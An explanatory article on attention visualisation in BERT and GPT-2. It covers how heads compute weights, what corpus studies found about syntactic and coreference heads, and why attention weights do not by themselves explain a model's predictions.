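# Attention visualisation in BERT and GPT-2: what attention heads pick out, and why attention weights do not explain predictions

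## How an attention head works in BERT and GPT-2

Attention visualisation is a way of studying a language model by drawing its attention weights, the numbers that set how much information each word in a text takes from each other word. A typical picture lists the words of a sentence in two columns and joins them with lines, which are heavier for larger weights. Much of the early work concerned BERT, which researchers at Google published in 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Some of the lines looked a good deal like grammar, running from a pronoun to the person it referred to, or from the letters of an acronym to the words they abbreviate.

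Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, namely how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, presented a tool for drawing the weights but allowed that attention may have limited value in explaining individual predictions. The two positions are compatible, because a number can have a clear meaning inside a calculation without explaining much about the result. Whether this is true of attention weights depends on the details of the calculation.

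### The two models

BERT and GPT-2 are both transformers, a type of network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Both first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and GPT-2's has 50,257. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. For example, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) shows that GPT-2 receives the word "Cane" as "C", with the space before it, followed by "ane". A line in an attention visualisation may therefore end at part of a word.

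The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the model sizes covered here, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the layers update at each token position. There are 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Each of these components computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back in. The feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another, so people study the heads to learn how a model connects two words.

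These figures are for BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and GPT-2 small, which has 117 million. Each model has 144 heads. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues used the name "GPT-2" for the largest of their four models, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, but attention studies mostly use the smallest.

BERT and GPT-2 differ in which tokens each token can draw on. In BERT, every token can draw on every other token, to the left or to the right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, could not train such a model to predict each word in turn, because each word would indirectly "see itself" through the other tokens, so they trained it to recover hidden words from the rest of the text. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random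 token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. This mix keeps the model from relying on the mask token, which never appears in later use.

BERT's input also includes two special tokens that don't represent words. [CLS] comes at the start of every input, and [SEP] comes at the end of each of the one or two text segments in it. In BERT's second training task, the model uses the final vector at [CLS] to predict whether the second segment followed the first in the source or came from elsewhere. Heads can attend to [CLS] and [SEP] as they can to any other token.

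GPT-2 has a simpler task than BERT. OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the final vector at each position is used to predict the next token. If a visualisation of GPT-2 shows a strong line from "she" back to "Mary", "she" is already in the text, so whatever the head moves along that line can affect only the words after "she" and cannot have helped the model choose "she". In BERT, a line may run in either direction, and the model predicts a hidden word at that word's own position.

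### From vectors to weights

An attention head starts by computing three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. In BERT-base and GPT-2 small each of these has 64 numbers, one twelfth of 768. The query of the token that receives information meets the key of each token that might supply it, and the head scores each pair by their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up the products). It divides each score by the square root of the vectors' length d, here √64 = 8, and passes the scores through a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. In symbols, the attention weight from token i to token j is

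Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole input in BERT and stops at the current token in GPT-2. Some papers, including the one by Clark and colleagues, omit the √d from the formula.

The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. It multiplies rᵢ by an output matrix, which turns the 64 numbers back into 768, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

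### One head by hand

This example uses invented numbers and applies a small attention head to the three tokens "Mary said she". The head's queries and keys have four entries, so √d = 2. To shorten the arithmetic, the value vectors have two entries and the residual stream has three. The query at "she" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
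|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| said | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| she | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. A picture of this head would show a heavy line from "she" to "Mary", a lighter one to "she" itself and a faint one to "said".

The weighted sum of the values is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33). If the output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), it turns this sum into (0.91, −0.91, 0.33). If the residual stream at "she" was (1, 0, 2), this head alone changes it to (1.91, −0.91, 2.33). The other heads in the layer add their outputs to the same vector.

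The middle token, "said", shows how the two models differ. Suppose its scaled scores for "Mary", "said" and "she" are 1, 0 and 1. In BERT, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. In GPT-2, "said" cannot attend to "she", which comes later, so the softmax covers only the other two scores and gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The score between "said" and "Mary" is the same in both models, but the line to "Mary" is much heavier in GPT-2 because the weights must sum to 1 and are shared among fewer tokens. The first token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself, so that weight is 1 whatever its query and key contain.

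### Routing and content

In the worked example the queries and keys played no further part once the weights were there, and the values played no part until then. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this separation the basis of a notation that much later work has adopted. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at token j, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the query, key, value and output matrices. The output of head h at token i is then

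h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The matrices W_Q and W_K appear only inside Aᵢⱼ, and always as the product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. This is the QK part of the head, and it does the routing: it settles which tokens the head reads from. The product W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV part. It settles the content, meaning what the head writes after reading. (Some papers, including that of García-Carrasco and colleagues, multiply the matrices in the opposite order, which changes nothing of substance.)

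Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the division is real. One would run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with the attention weights fixed at those values. In a model made only of attention heads, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the routing is now constant.

A small defect they found in their one-layer models illustrates the same separation. A single head can help predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" if "in" and "at" each attend back to "keep" and the head's output raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". But that output depends only on the token the head reads from, here "keep", so the head can't favour "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at". It therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. An attention visualisation would show sensible links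 from "in" and "at" to "keep" but not the error, which lies entirely in the OV part.

The miniature head allows a starker version. Reverse the sign of every entry in its output matrix. The weights stay at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the picture does not change by a pixel, but the head now writes (−0.91, 0.91, −0.33). If the first entry of the residual stream happened to favour some word as the next token, the original head would promote that word and the altered head would suppress it. *Attention Head Labels*, a set of online research notes, makes the same observation about heatmaps. Nor does a heavy line mean that the head copies the whole of what it reads. The 768 numbers at "Mary" must pass through a value vector of 64, and the head may carry over only some property of the word. In models somewhat larger than their toy examples, Elhage and colleagues often observed heads that copy a mixture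 of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. (Value vectors also differ in length, and different sets of weights can sometimes give the same output; both complications need a fuller treatment.)

The framework fits BERT and GPT-2 less neatly than the models it was developed for, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Its algebra also sets aside layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. GPT-2 applies this step to the input of each component, leaving the running sum intact, whereas BERT rescales the sum itself after each addition. In both models, a head in a late layer reads vectors that earlier layers have already altered. By layer 8, the residual stream at "Mary" may hold information from other tokens, so a line to that position represents attention to all of that information. The distinction between routing and content still holds, because within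 any one head the weights come from the queries and keys and the content comes from the values.

### What a picture leaves open

Where an attention head reads from, what it moves, and whether the prediction depends on it are three separate questions. A reader who sees a heavy line from "she" to "Mary" may confuse them and conclude that the model has identified who "she" is and used the answer.

An attention visualisation shows only which tokens a head takes information from. To find out what information the head moves, researchers have to examine the value vectors and the output matrix. Even then, the prediction may not depend on that information, because another head may supply it too or later layers may not use it. Researchers determine whether the prediction depends on it by intervening in the model, in two main ways.

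Ablation removes a component's output to test how the model performs without it. The crudest form replaces the output with zeros, which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so the component can seem more important than it is. García-Carrasco and colleagues use mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a whole dataset and so removes only the information specific to each example.

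Activation patching replaces a component's internal value with the value it takes on a different input. For instance, to test how GPT-2 small completes an acronym for "Cane Knee Lender", García-Carrasco and colleagues also run the model on "Cane Knee Tandem", copy one head's output from that run into the original run, and measure how much the preference for "L" falls. They measure this preference by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right next token minus its score for a wrong one (here, the highest-scoring wrong letter). The second input determines what the test can detect. A head that carries only the first letter of the phrase would show no effect here, because both phrases begin with "Cane".

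If removing or altering a component makes a behaviour fail, the component is causally necessary for that behaviour. A head may still have been producing the behaviour even if the behaviour persists after the head is removed, because a second head can take over.

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The line from "she" to "Mary" is highly plausible because an English speaker would connect the two words in the same way, but this resemblance is no evidence that the output depended on the line. A faithful explanation might involve a dozen heads with diffuse, unremarkable patterns that are unlikely to be chosen for a figure.

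### How papers number the heads

Papers identify a head by its layer and its number within that layer, as in 8.11 (García-Carrasco and colleagues) or 5-4 (Clark and colleagues). Some papers count from 0 and others from 1, so 5-4 could mean the fifth head of the sixth layer or the fourth head of the fifth layer. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, Vig numbers layers and heads from 0 to 11, as do García-Carrasco and colleagues and Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019). Other papers number them from 1 to 12. A paper on such a model that mentions a layer or head 0 therefore counts from 0, and one that mentions a layer or head 12 counts from 1.

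## What attention pictures show across the heads

A sentence produces 144 attention patterns in BERT-base or GPT-2 small, one for each head, and 384 in BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Researchers have built tools for browsing these patterns, and have computed statistics over thousands of sentences to check whether what a few pictures suggest holds in general. It does for some grammatical relations, but for others the best head does little better than a rule that always picks the neighbouring word.

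### BertViz and its three views

Vig presented the open-source tool BertViz in 2019. It builds on a tool that Llion Jones wrote in 2017 for the original transformer, which had one stack of layers for processing the input text and another for generating the output. Jones's tool drew the attention patterns of a layer's heads on top of one another. Vig adapted it to BERT and GPT-2, which have one stack each, and added two more views.

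The attention-head view shows words in two columns, with lines between them. Each head has its own colour, and a user can overlay several heads from one layer or select a token to see only the lines from that token. For BERT, a user can also show only the lines that run from one text segment to the other.

The model view shrinks this drawing to a thumbnail and arranges all the heads in a grid, with one row per layer and one column per head. The thumbnails leave out the words but keep the pattern's shape. In GPT-2, a head in which each token attends to itself appears as horizontal stripes, and one in which every token attends to the first token appears as a triangle. In BERT, heads that link the two text segments look cross-hatched. Vig suggests that someone studying how BERT recognises paraphrases could spot these heads in the grid and enlarge them.

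The neuron view shows how one head calculates its attention weights. For a chosen token, it displays the 64 numbers of the query, the key of each token the query is compared with, the products of their matching entries, the dot products and the final weights. Vig's example is layer 1, head 10 of GPT-2, where the weights fall steadily with distance. The queries are almost identical at every position except the first, so the weights depend little on what the words are, and a few of the 64 entries produce most of the decline. Vig proposed that changing those entries could control how far back the head attends, perhaps to give the model a longer context for a scientific text than for a children's story, but did not test the idea.

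All three views show only attention weights, so a reader can see which tokens a head attends to but not what information it takes from them. Vig left the value vectors to future work, both here and in an earlier paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019). In the earlier paper, Vig also planned to measure how attention affects predictions across a range of tasks.

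### Patterns that recur

The simplest heads depend mainly on position. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and found four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, that on average give more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others, all in the first six layers, give more than half to the next token. GPT-2 also has previous-token heads, but it can't have next-token heads because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

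Other heads spread their attention widely. The usual measure of this is entropy, which for token i is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ

The entropy of an attention distribution is 0 when one token receives all the weight, and ln n when n tokens receive equal shares. In BERT's lower layers, Clark and colleagues found heads that typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention. Such a head outputs close to an average over the whole text. The [CLS] token also attends very broadly in the last layer, with an entropy of 3.89, the same as an even spread over about 49 tokens. This fits BERT's training, in which the final vector at [CLS] has to summarise the whole input.

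The patterns that attracted the most interest depend on the words themselves. In GPT-2, layer 8, head 6 links the items in a list, and other heads connect paired quotation marks or brackets. Layer 5, head 1 links words in repeated phrases. Its attention spans 14.2 tokens on average, the longest distance of any head in the model, but its entropy is among the lowest, at 0.41. Other heads connect acronyms to the phrases they shorten, and one links "She" to "nurse" in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse.

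Several GPT-2 patterns make more sense given the next word. In layer 11, head 2, commas attend to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia" and "Amman, Jordan". Vig and Belinkov suggest that this helps the model predict the state or country. In layer 11, head 10, the last word of a noun phrase attends to the main noun. In "the success of the Archimedes in British schools was due partly to its predecessor", "schools" attends to "success", whose verb, "was", comes next.

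### How researchers pick examples

Vig and Belinkov found these last two patterns by ranking 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each head, using the largest weight the head gave from any one token to any other, and then reading the sentences at the top. This is a good way to find what a head responds to most sharply, but it reveals little about what the head does the rest of the time. A head that linked commas to place names in 50 sentences and did something different in the other 99,950 could produce the same list as a head that linked them consistently. Vig and Belinkov note that most heads captured more than one type of pattern.

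A head's purpose is even harder to infer from such a list. One of the published examples for the comma head is a sentence about a character who "was born in Towson, as well as residing in a town house". The comma attends to "Towson", but no state follows. The example still fits the suggested purpose, because the head operates before the next word is available and a prediction of a state may be wrong, but it fits equally well with purposes nobody has thought of. The evidence for the suggested purpose is that it seems sensible to someone reading the sentences.

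With 144 heads and any number of sentences to try, a patient user of a tool such as BertViz will find a striking pattern somewhere. To learn whether the pattern is typical, the user has to count how often it occurs across many sentences.

### Measuring attention over a corpus

For their counts, Vig and Belinkov used 10,000 of the Wikipedia sentences, which were not part of GPT-2's training data. They compared the attention weights with grammatical labels from spaCy, an automatic parser. Most of their measures are weighted averages of the same form:

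M = Σ Aᵢⱼ(x) · f(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σ Aᵢⱼ(x)

Both sums run over every sentence x and every pair of tokens in which j does not come after i. The function f determines what M measures:

- For part-of-speech share, f is 1 if the token receiving attention has a given tag, such as noun, and 0 otherwise.
- For dependency alignment, f is 1 if the two tokens stand in a dependency relation, and 0 otherwise.
- For attention distance, f is the number of positions between the two tokens.

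A dependency relation is a direct grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its object or "the" and its noun. In dependency grammar, every word except one depends on exactly one other word. Linguists call that other word the head, but Vig and Belinkov call it the parent, which avoids confusion with attention heads. They regarded attention to the first token, which made up more than half of the total, as null attention and left it out.

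Some heads favour particular parts of speech. Nouns receive 43% of the attention in layer 9, head 0, compared with 21% in the average head. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gives the tag more than twice its average share. These preferences also vary somewhat with depth. The five heads that attend most to determiners such as "the" are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three. Attention spans the greatest distances in the deepest layers, although the distances can vary widely between heads in the same layer.

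Dependency alignment is highest in what Vig and Belinkov call the middle layers, peaking at layers 2 to 4 in a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. Attention also spans the shortest distances in these layers, and across all 144 heads, distance and alignment have a correlation of −0.73. This correlation is a reason for caution, because most dependency relations are short and a head could score well simply by attending to nearby tokens. In this corpus, two adjacent tokens have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, compared with 7% for tokens five positions apart and 2% for tokens ten apart.

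In GPT-2, layer 4, head 11 only attends to the previous token, and it would do the same in a list of random words. It has the highest dependency alignment in the model, at 0.42, because two neighbouring words have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, so the score doesn't show that the head responds to grammar.

Vig and Belinkov could identify this head because they had a further measure, attention variability, which compares the weights in each sentence with the average weights for the same positions:

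Variability = Σ |Aᵢⱼ(x) − Āᵢⱼ| / (2 Σ Aᵢⱼ(x))

Here Āᵢⱼ is the average weight from position i to position j over all sentences. If a head always puts its full weight on the previous token, every weight equals its average and the variability is 0. If a head instead puts its full weight on one of four earlier positions, each equally often, depending on the words, the average weight for each position is 0.25. In any one sentence, the weight on the chosen position differs from its average by 0.75, and the weights on the other three differ by 0.25 each. These differences add up to 1.5, and halving that gives a variability of 0.75. Layer 4, head 11 has a variability of 0.004.

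The study's general baseline was the share of all token pairs that are in a dependency relation. This baseline is easy to beat because most token pairs are far apart, and very few of those are related. Clark and colleagues ran a fairer test on BERT by checking whether a head finds a relation more often than the best positional rule does.

### BERT's heads as parsers

Clark and colleagues treated each head of BERT-base as a classifier that needs no training. The head's prediction for a given word is the other word to which that word attends most. They checked these predictions against the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text, and tested each head in both directions (from a word to its grammatical parent and the reverse). Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, they summed the attention weights going to those tokens and averaged the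 weights coming from them.

They then found the best head and the best fixed offset for each relation. A fixed offset of −2, for example, always predicts the word two places to the left.

| Relation | Example of a word and its parent | Best head | Accuracy of head (%) | Accuracy of best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | "up" and "gave" in "gave up" | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | "the" and "letter" | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
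| Direct object | "letter" and "wrote" | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | "her" and "letter" | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | "garden" and "in" | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | "long" and "letter" | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "share" and "price" | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | "Mary" and "wrote" | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

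The accuracy column alone would be misleading. The head for verb particles has the highest accuracy in the table, but particles nearly always follow their verb directly, so a rule that picks the previous word gets 91.4%. The head for nouns that modify other nouns beats its baseline by only 0.2 points. The head for direct objects, 8-10, improves on its baseline much more. It finds the right verb 86.8% of the time, while no fixed offset exceeds 40.0%, because the distance between a verb and its object varies with the articles and adjectives in between. Determiners are similar, because any number of adjectives may separate "the" from its noun.

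The best single head finds the grammatical parent of 34.5% of words, against 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. Clark and colleagues conclude that individual heads do not capture dependency structure as a whole, and they note that their pictures show the relations for which heads do particularly well. They also found that head 5-4 does well at a separate task, linking mentions of the same person or thing.

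The scoring counts only which word has the largest weight, so a word with a weight of 0.12 counts as much as one with 0.95, even if the next word has 0.11. It also ignores [CLS] and [SEP], so a head can give nearly all of its attention to [SEP] and still get credit for the small remainder. Clark and colleagues report that including these tokens does not significantly change the accuracy of most heads. The percentages still describe how words rank by attention weight, not how much information moves between them.

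Choosing the best head after seeing the scores can also make the results look better than they are. With 144 heads and two directions, there are 288 candidates for each relation, and the best one can score well by luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) provided a check on this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, which repeated the analysis on BERT-large, on RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained for longer on more data) and on a BERT-large with random weights. For direct objects, the best of the 384 heads in the trained BERT-large reached 86.4%, very close to the figure for BERT-base. The best positional rule reached 40.5%, and the best head in the random network reached 12.9%, so luck in picking heads can't account for the result. For adjectives, the gain was again small, with 84.0% for the best head and 78.7% for the positional rule.

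Luck may matter more for rare relations. On clauses that serve as subjects, BERT-large scored 48.1%, and a copy with further training on inference between sentences scored 63.0%. Htut and colleagues took this gain as part of the evidence that such training helps with long-distance relations. But every score they report for this relation is a rounded multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test set held only 27 examples and that the gain was four examples. The random network also had its best score on this relation, at 22.2%.

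Htut and colleagues then looked for a single head whose weights would yield a complete parse of a sentence. They treated a head's weights as the strengths of links between words and computed the tree with the largest total strength. They supplied the correct root of the tree, but the results were not much better than those of a right-branching tree, which was not given the root. BERT and RoBERTa seem to have heads that specialise in some relations, but no single head that parses whole sentences.

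### Combining the heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, a parser could combine them, provided it knew which head to trust for which word. Clark and colleagues trained a small model of this kind, called a probe, on top of BERT's attention weights while leaving BERT itself unchanged. In its simplest form, the probability that word i is the parent of word j is

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ Aᵏⱼᵢ )

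where k runs over the heads and Aᵏᵢⱼ is the weight from word i to word j in head k. The probe learns two numbers for each head, wₖ and uₖ, which give its credit for attention in each direction. With 144 heads this makes only 288 numbers. A larger version also receives a GloVe vector for each of the two words, which is a fixed representation of a word that doesn't depend on its context. This lets the probe learn, for instance, to rely on head 8-11 when one of the words is "the".

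| What the probe or rule uses | Words given the right parent (%) |
|---|---|
| The next word, always | 26 |
| Attention from a BERT with random weights, plus GloVe | 30 |
| Distance between the words, plus GloVe | 58 |
| BERT's attention alone | 61 |
| BERT's attention, plus GloVe | 77 |

The probe's score of 77% is the main evidence that BERT's attention as a whole contains a good deal of English syntax. The probe's own training on the treebank can't explain all of the 77%, because the same probe with the same word vectors scores only 30% when the attention comes from a BERT that has kept its trained word and position vectors but has random values everywhere else.

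However, the comparison with the random network makes attention look more useful than the comparison with a network given only the identity of the two words and the distance between them does. That second network gets 58%, and BERT's attention without word vectors gets barely more, at 61%. The clearest measure of what attention adds is the gap between 58% and the 77% reached by attention with word vectors. This is still a large gain, but over half of the correct answers could be found without attention.

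### Newer models

BERT still dominates this literature. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that 30% of the individual results concern BERT itself and 58% concern BERT or its variants. Some studies have adapted the method to models like GPT-2, in which words can't attend to later ones. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, predicted each word's parent from its strongest attention link, whether that link ran from the word to an earlier one or from a later word to it. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses a similar adaptation to study words such as determiners and prepositions.

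Aoyama and Wilcox applied their measure to small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves and to Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. The syntactic patterns appeared abruptly. In a two-layer GPT-2, the score rose sharply between 16 million and 64 million tokens of training. In Pythia it jumped at around 512 million tokens, and performance on grammatical tests rose almost immediately afterwards. So specialised heads also occur outside BERT, though the small GPT-2 models here are much smaller than current systems.

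*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, in translation, some heads in the newer models EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 serve several relations, sometimes across different languages and grammatical phenomena. A label such as "the direct object head" may therefore describe only one of a head's uses. In one EuroLLM model, a head attended strongly along a relation relevant to inflection, but modifying the head did not change accuracy.

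Distance between words also remains a problem for probes that recover grammar from a model's internal vectors instead of its attention weights. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that some relations are much easier to recover than others. Most of this variation follows from how far apart the related words usually are and how diverse the parent words are. The finding held across models of different sizes and designs.

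### Readable syntax and used syntax

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, treats specialised heads as part of the evidence that language models process syntax in a nearly discrete way, somewhat like a system of rules. The measurements above make it hard to deny that some heads track grammatical relations, but they do not establish that the model uses those heads to process syntax.

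A probe takes all of BERT's attention weights at once and learns from a treebank which ones to use. No part of BERT does this. Its later layers receive only what the heads write to the residual stream, not the weights themselves. Setting the output matrix of a last-layer head to zero would leave the probe's 77% unchanged, even though the head would no longer contribute to BERT's predictions.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's scores on syntactic probes predict how well it handles grammar. They trained three probes, one inspired by Clark and colleagues, on the internal vectors of 32 open models. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. None of the three probes' scores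 significantly predicted the models' overall BLiMP scores, and the estimated effect for the probe inspired by Clark and colleagues was zero.

The comparison within single sentences was no better. On some of the harder tests, such as subject-verb agreement, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the decisive link. The probe's success matched the model's on only 40–60% of pairs, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect, since a model could rely on its syntactic information and still fail for other reasons, but it means that a good probe score is a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

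Training experiments give some evidence on the other side. Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on attention between words and their grammatical parents. These models did worse on BLiMP than a model without the penalty, and the stronger penalty did more harm. Syntactic attention, or something else that uses the same connections between words, appears to help a model learn grammar. The penalty is imprecise, however, because it blocks any information that would have moved between those words. Aoyama and Wilcox also cite Chen and colleagues, who had earlier trained BERT from 25 random starting points and found no significant correlation between how syntactic the attention was and how well the model did on BLiMP.

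Few studies test this by intervening in a trained model. Graichen and colleagues found that 81% of the methods in their review were purely observational. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) intervened on four heads of GPT-2 small that link verbs to their subjects. Earlier work had selected these heads by comparing them with a positional baseline, so they don't simply attend to the previous token. The test sentences contained a subject and a distracting noun, as in "The woman by the window is", where "amused" suits the woman and "dusty" suits the window. At the verb, Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to "window".

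Timkey and Linzen scored the model's preference between the two continuations on a scale where 1 matches its preference after "The woman is" and 0 matches its preference after "The window is". When all four heads were redirected to the wrong noun, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The heads have some influence, but the model still favoured the true subject. Redirecting four randomly chosen heads instead had a larger effect in 12.32% of the random resamplings of the data. This was above the 5% threshold they had set, and too high to credit the subject heads with a special role. On a second measure, which covers every possible next word, the figure was 3.46%, which met the threshold.

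The study used only 48 sentences with one grammatical structure. To explain the result, Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may reach the verb by other routes, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and kept their patterns afterwards. They could not test the second explanation because OpenAI has not released copies of GPT-2 from the middle of its training.

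## Coreference: heads that link a mention to its antecedent

Coreference is the relation between expressions, called mentions, that refer to the same person or thing. An earlier mention is the antecedent of a later one. The two can be several sentences apart, whereas a verb and its subject are in the same sentence, usually a few words apart. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example "I voted for Nader because he was most aligned with my values", where "he" refers to Nader, and "I" and "my" both refer to the speaker. Grammar alone would allow "he" to be some other man, but readers choose Nader because that reading makes sense.

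### A BERT head that picks antecedents

Clark and colleagues looked for a head in BERT-base that makes such links. They used CoNLL-2012, a collection of texts with coreferent mentions marked, and cut the documents to 128 tokens to save memory. For each mention that had an antecedent, they took the mention's main word ("senator" in "the new senator from Ohio"). As in their grammar tests, they treated the word that this main word attended to most as the head's prediction. They counted the prediction as correct if it was the main word of any of the mention's antecedents.

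They compared the heads with three simple methods. One picks the nearest other mention, and another picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The third is a small rule-based system that looks first for a mention with identical text, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally for any other mention. If several mentions qualify at the same step, it picks the nearest.

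| Method | All mentions (%) | Pronouns (%) | Proper names (%) | Other noun phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

Head 5-4 comes within four points of the rule-based system, although nobody trained BERT to resolve coreference. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) remarks that this "would seem to require quite a lot of syntactic knowledge". The table gives some reason to doubt that, because the rule-based system does slightly better and uses hardly any syntax. Once it has the main word of each mention, it only compares words and checks a few features such as gender.

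In the pronoun column, the correct antecedent can be another pronoun, so a head that links "he" to an earlier "he" is right even if it never finds the name. This probably happens often, since matching main words gets 47% of pronouns right, and a pronoun normally matches only the same pronoun. The 64% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the head traces a pronoun to a name.

Head 5-4 improves on word matching most for pronouns and for noun phrases other than names. For the noun phrases, Clark and colleagues suggest that the head may be capable of "fuzzy matching between synonyms". Such a head would link "the firm" to "the company" because the words have similar meanings, even if they referred to different companies.

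The test is also easier than full coreference resolution. It supplies the mentions and scores only those that have an antecedent, so the head does not have to detect that a name is new to the text or that the "it" in "it is raining" refers to nothing. The head also does not have to group all the mentions of each person or thing. Clark and colleagues cite a neural coreference system that scored 83%, but it was tested on full documents and with different mention detection, so the comparison is rough.

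Clark and colleagues do not mention using separate documents to choose the head. They appear to have picked head 5-4 from 144 by its score on the same data they used for the reported result, which would make the 65% somewhat optimistic. Its 13-point lead over word matching is unlikely to be luck if the test covers thousands of mentions, but they do not say how many it covers. They also did not repeat the coreference test on a BERT with random weights.

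Even a perfect score would not show whether BERT uses the link, because Clark and colleagues did not alter head 5-4 or measure any prediction that might depend on it. A head that connects a visible "he" to "Nader" may also behave differently when a mask token replaces "he", since its query then has to come from the surrounding text.

### Reflexive pronouns

English grammar restricts what "himself" can refer to much more than what "he" can refer to. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" can only refer to the lord, because "the prince" is inside a clause that describes the lord. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) used sentences like this in *Open Sesame* to test whether attention in BERT-base follows the rule.

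In each layer, they averaged the attention between the reflexive pronoun and each candidate noun phrase over all 12 heads. If a₁ is the average for the true antecedent and the sum covers all the candidates, their confusion score is

C = −log₂( a₁ / Σᵢ aᵢ )

The score is 0 if the antecedent receives all the attention that goes to the candidates. An even split gives 1 for two candidates and 1.58 for three. Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each type and averaged the scores over the layers. In the examples below, "himself" can refer only to the lord, so perfect attention would score 0 in each.

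| Example | Score for an even split | Mean confusion score |
|---|---|---|
| The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself | 1 | 0.99 |
| The lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself | 1 | 0.89 |
| The lord could comfort the witch by himself | 1 | 0.92 |
| The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.49 |
| The lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.39 |

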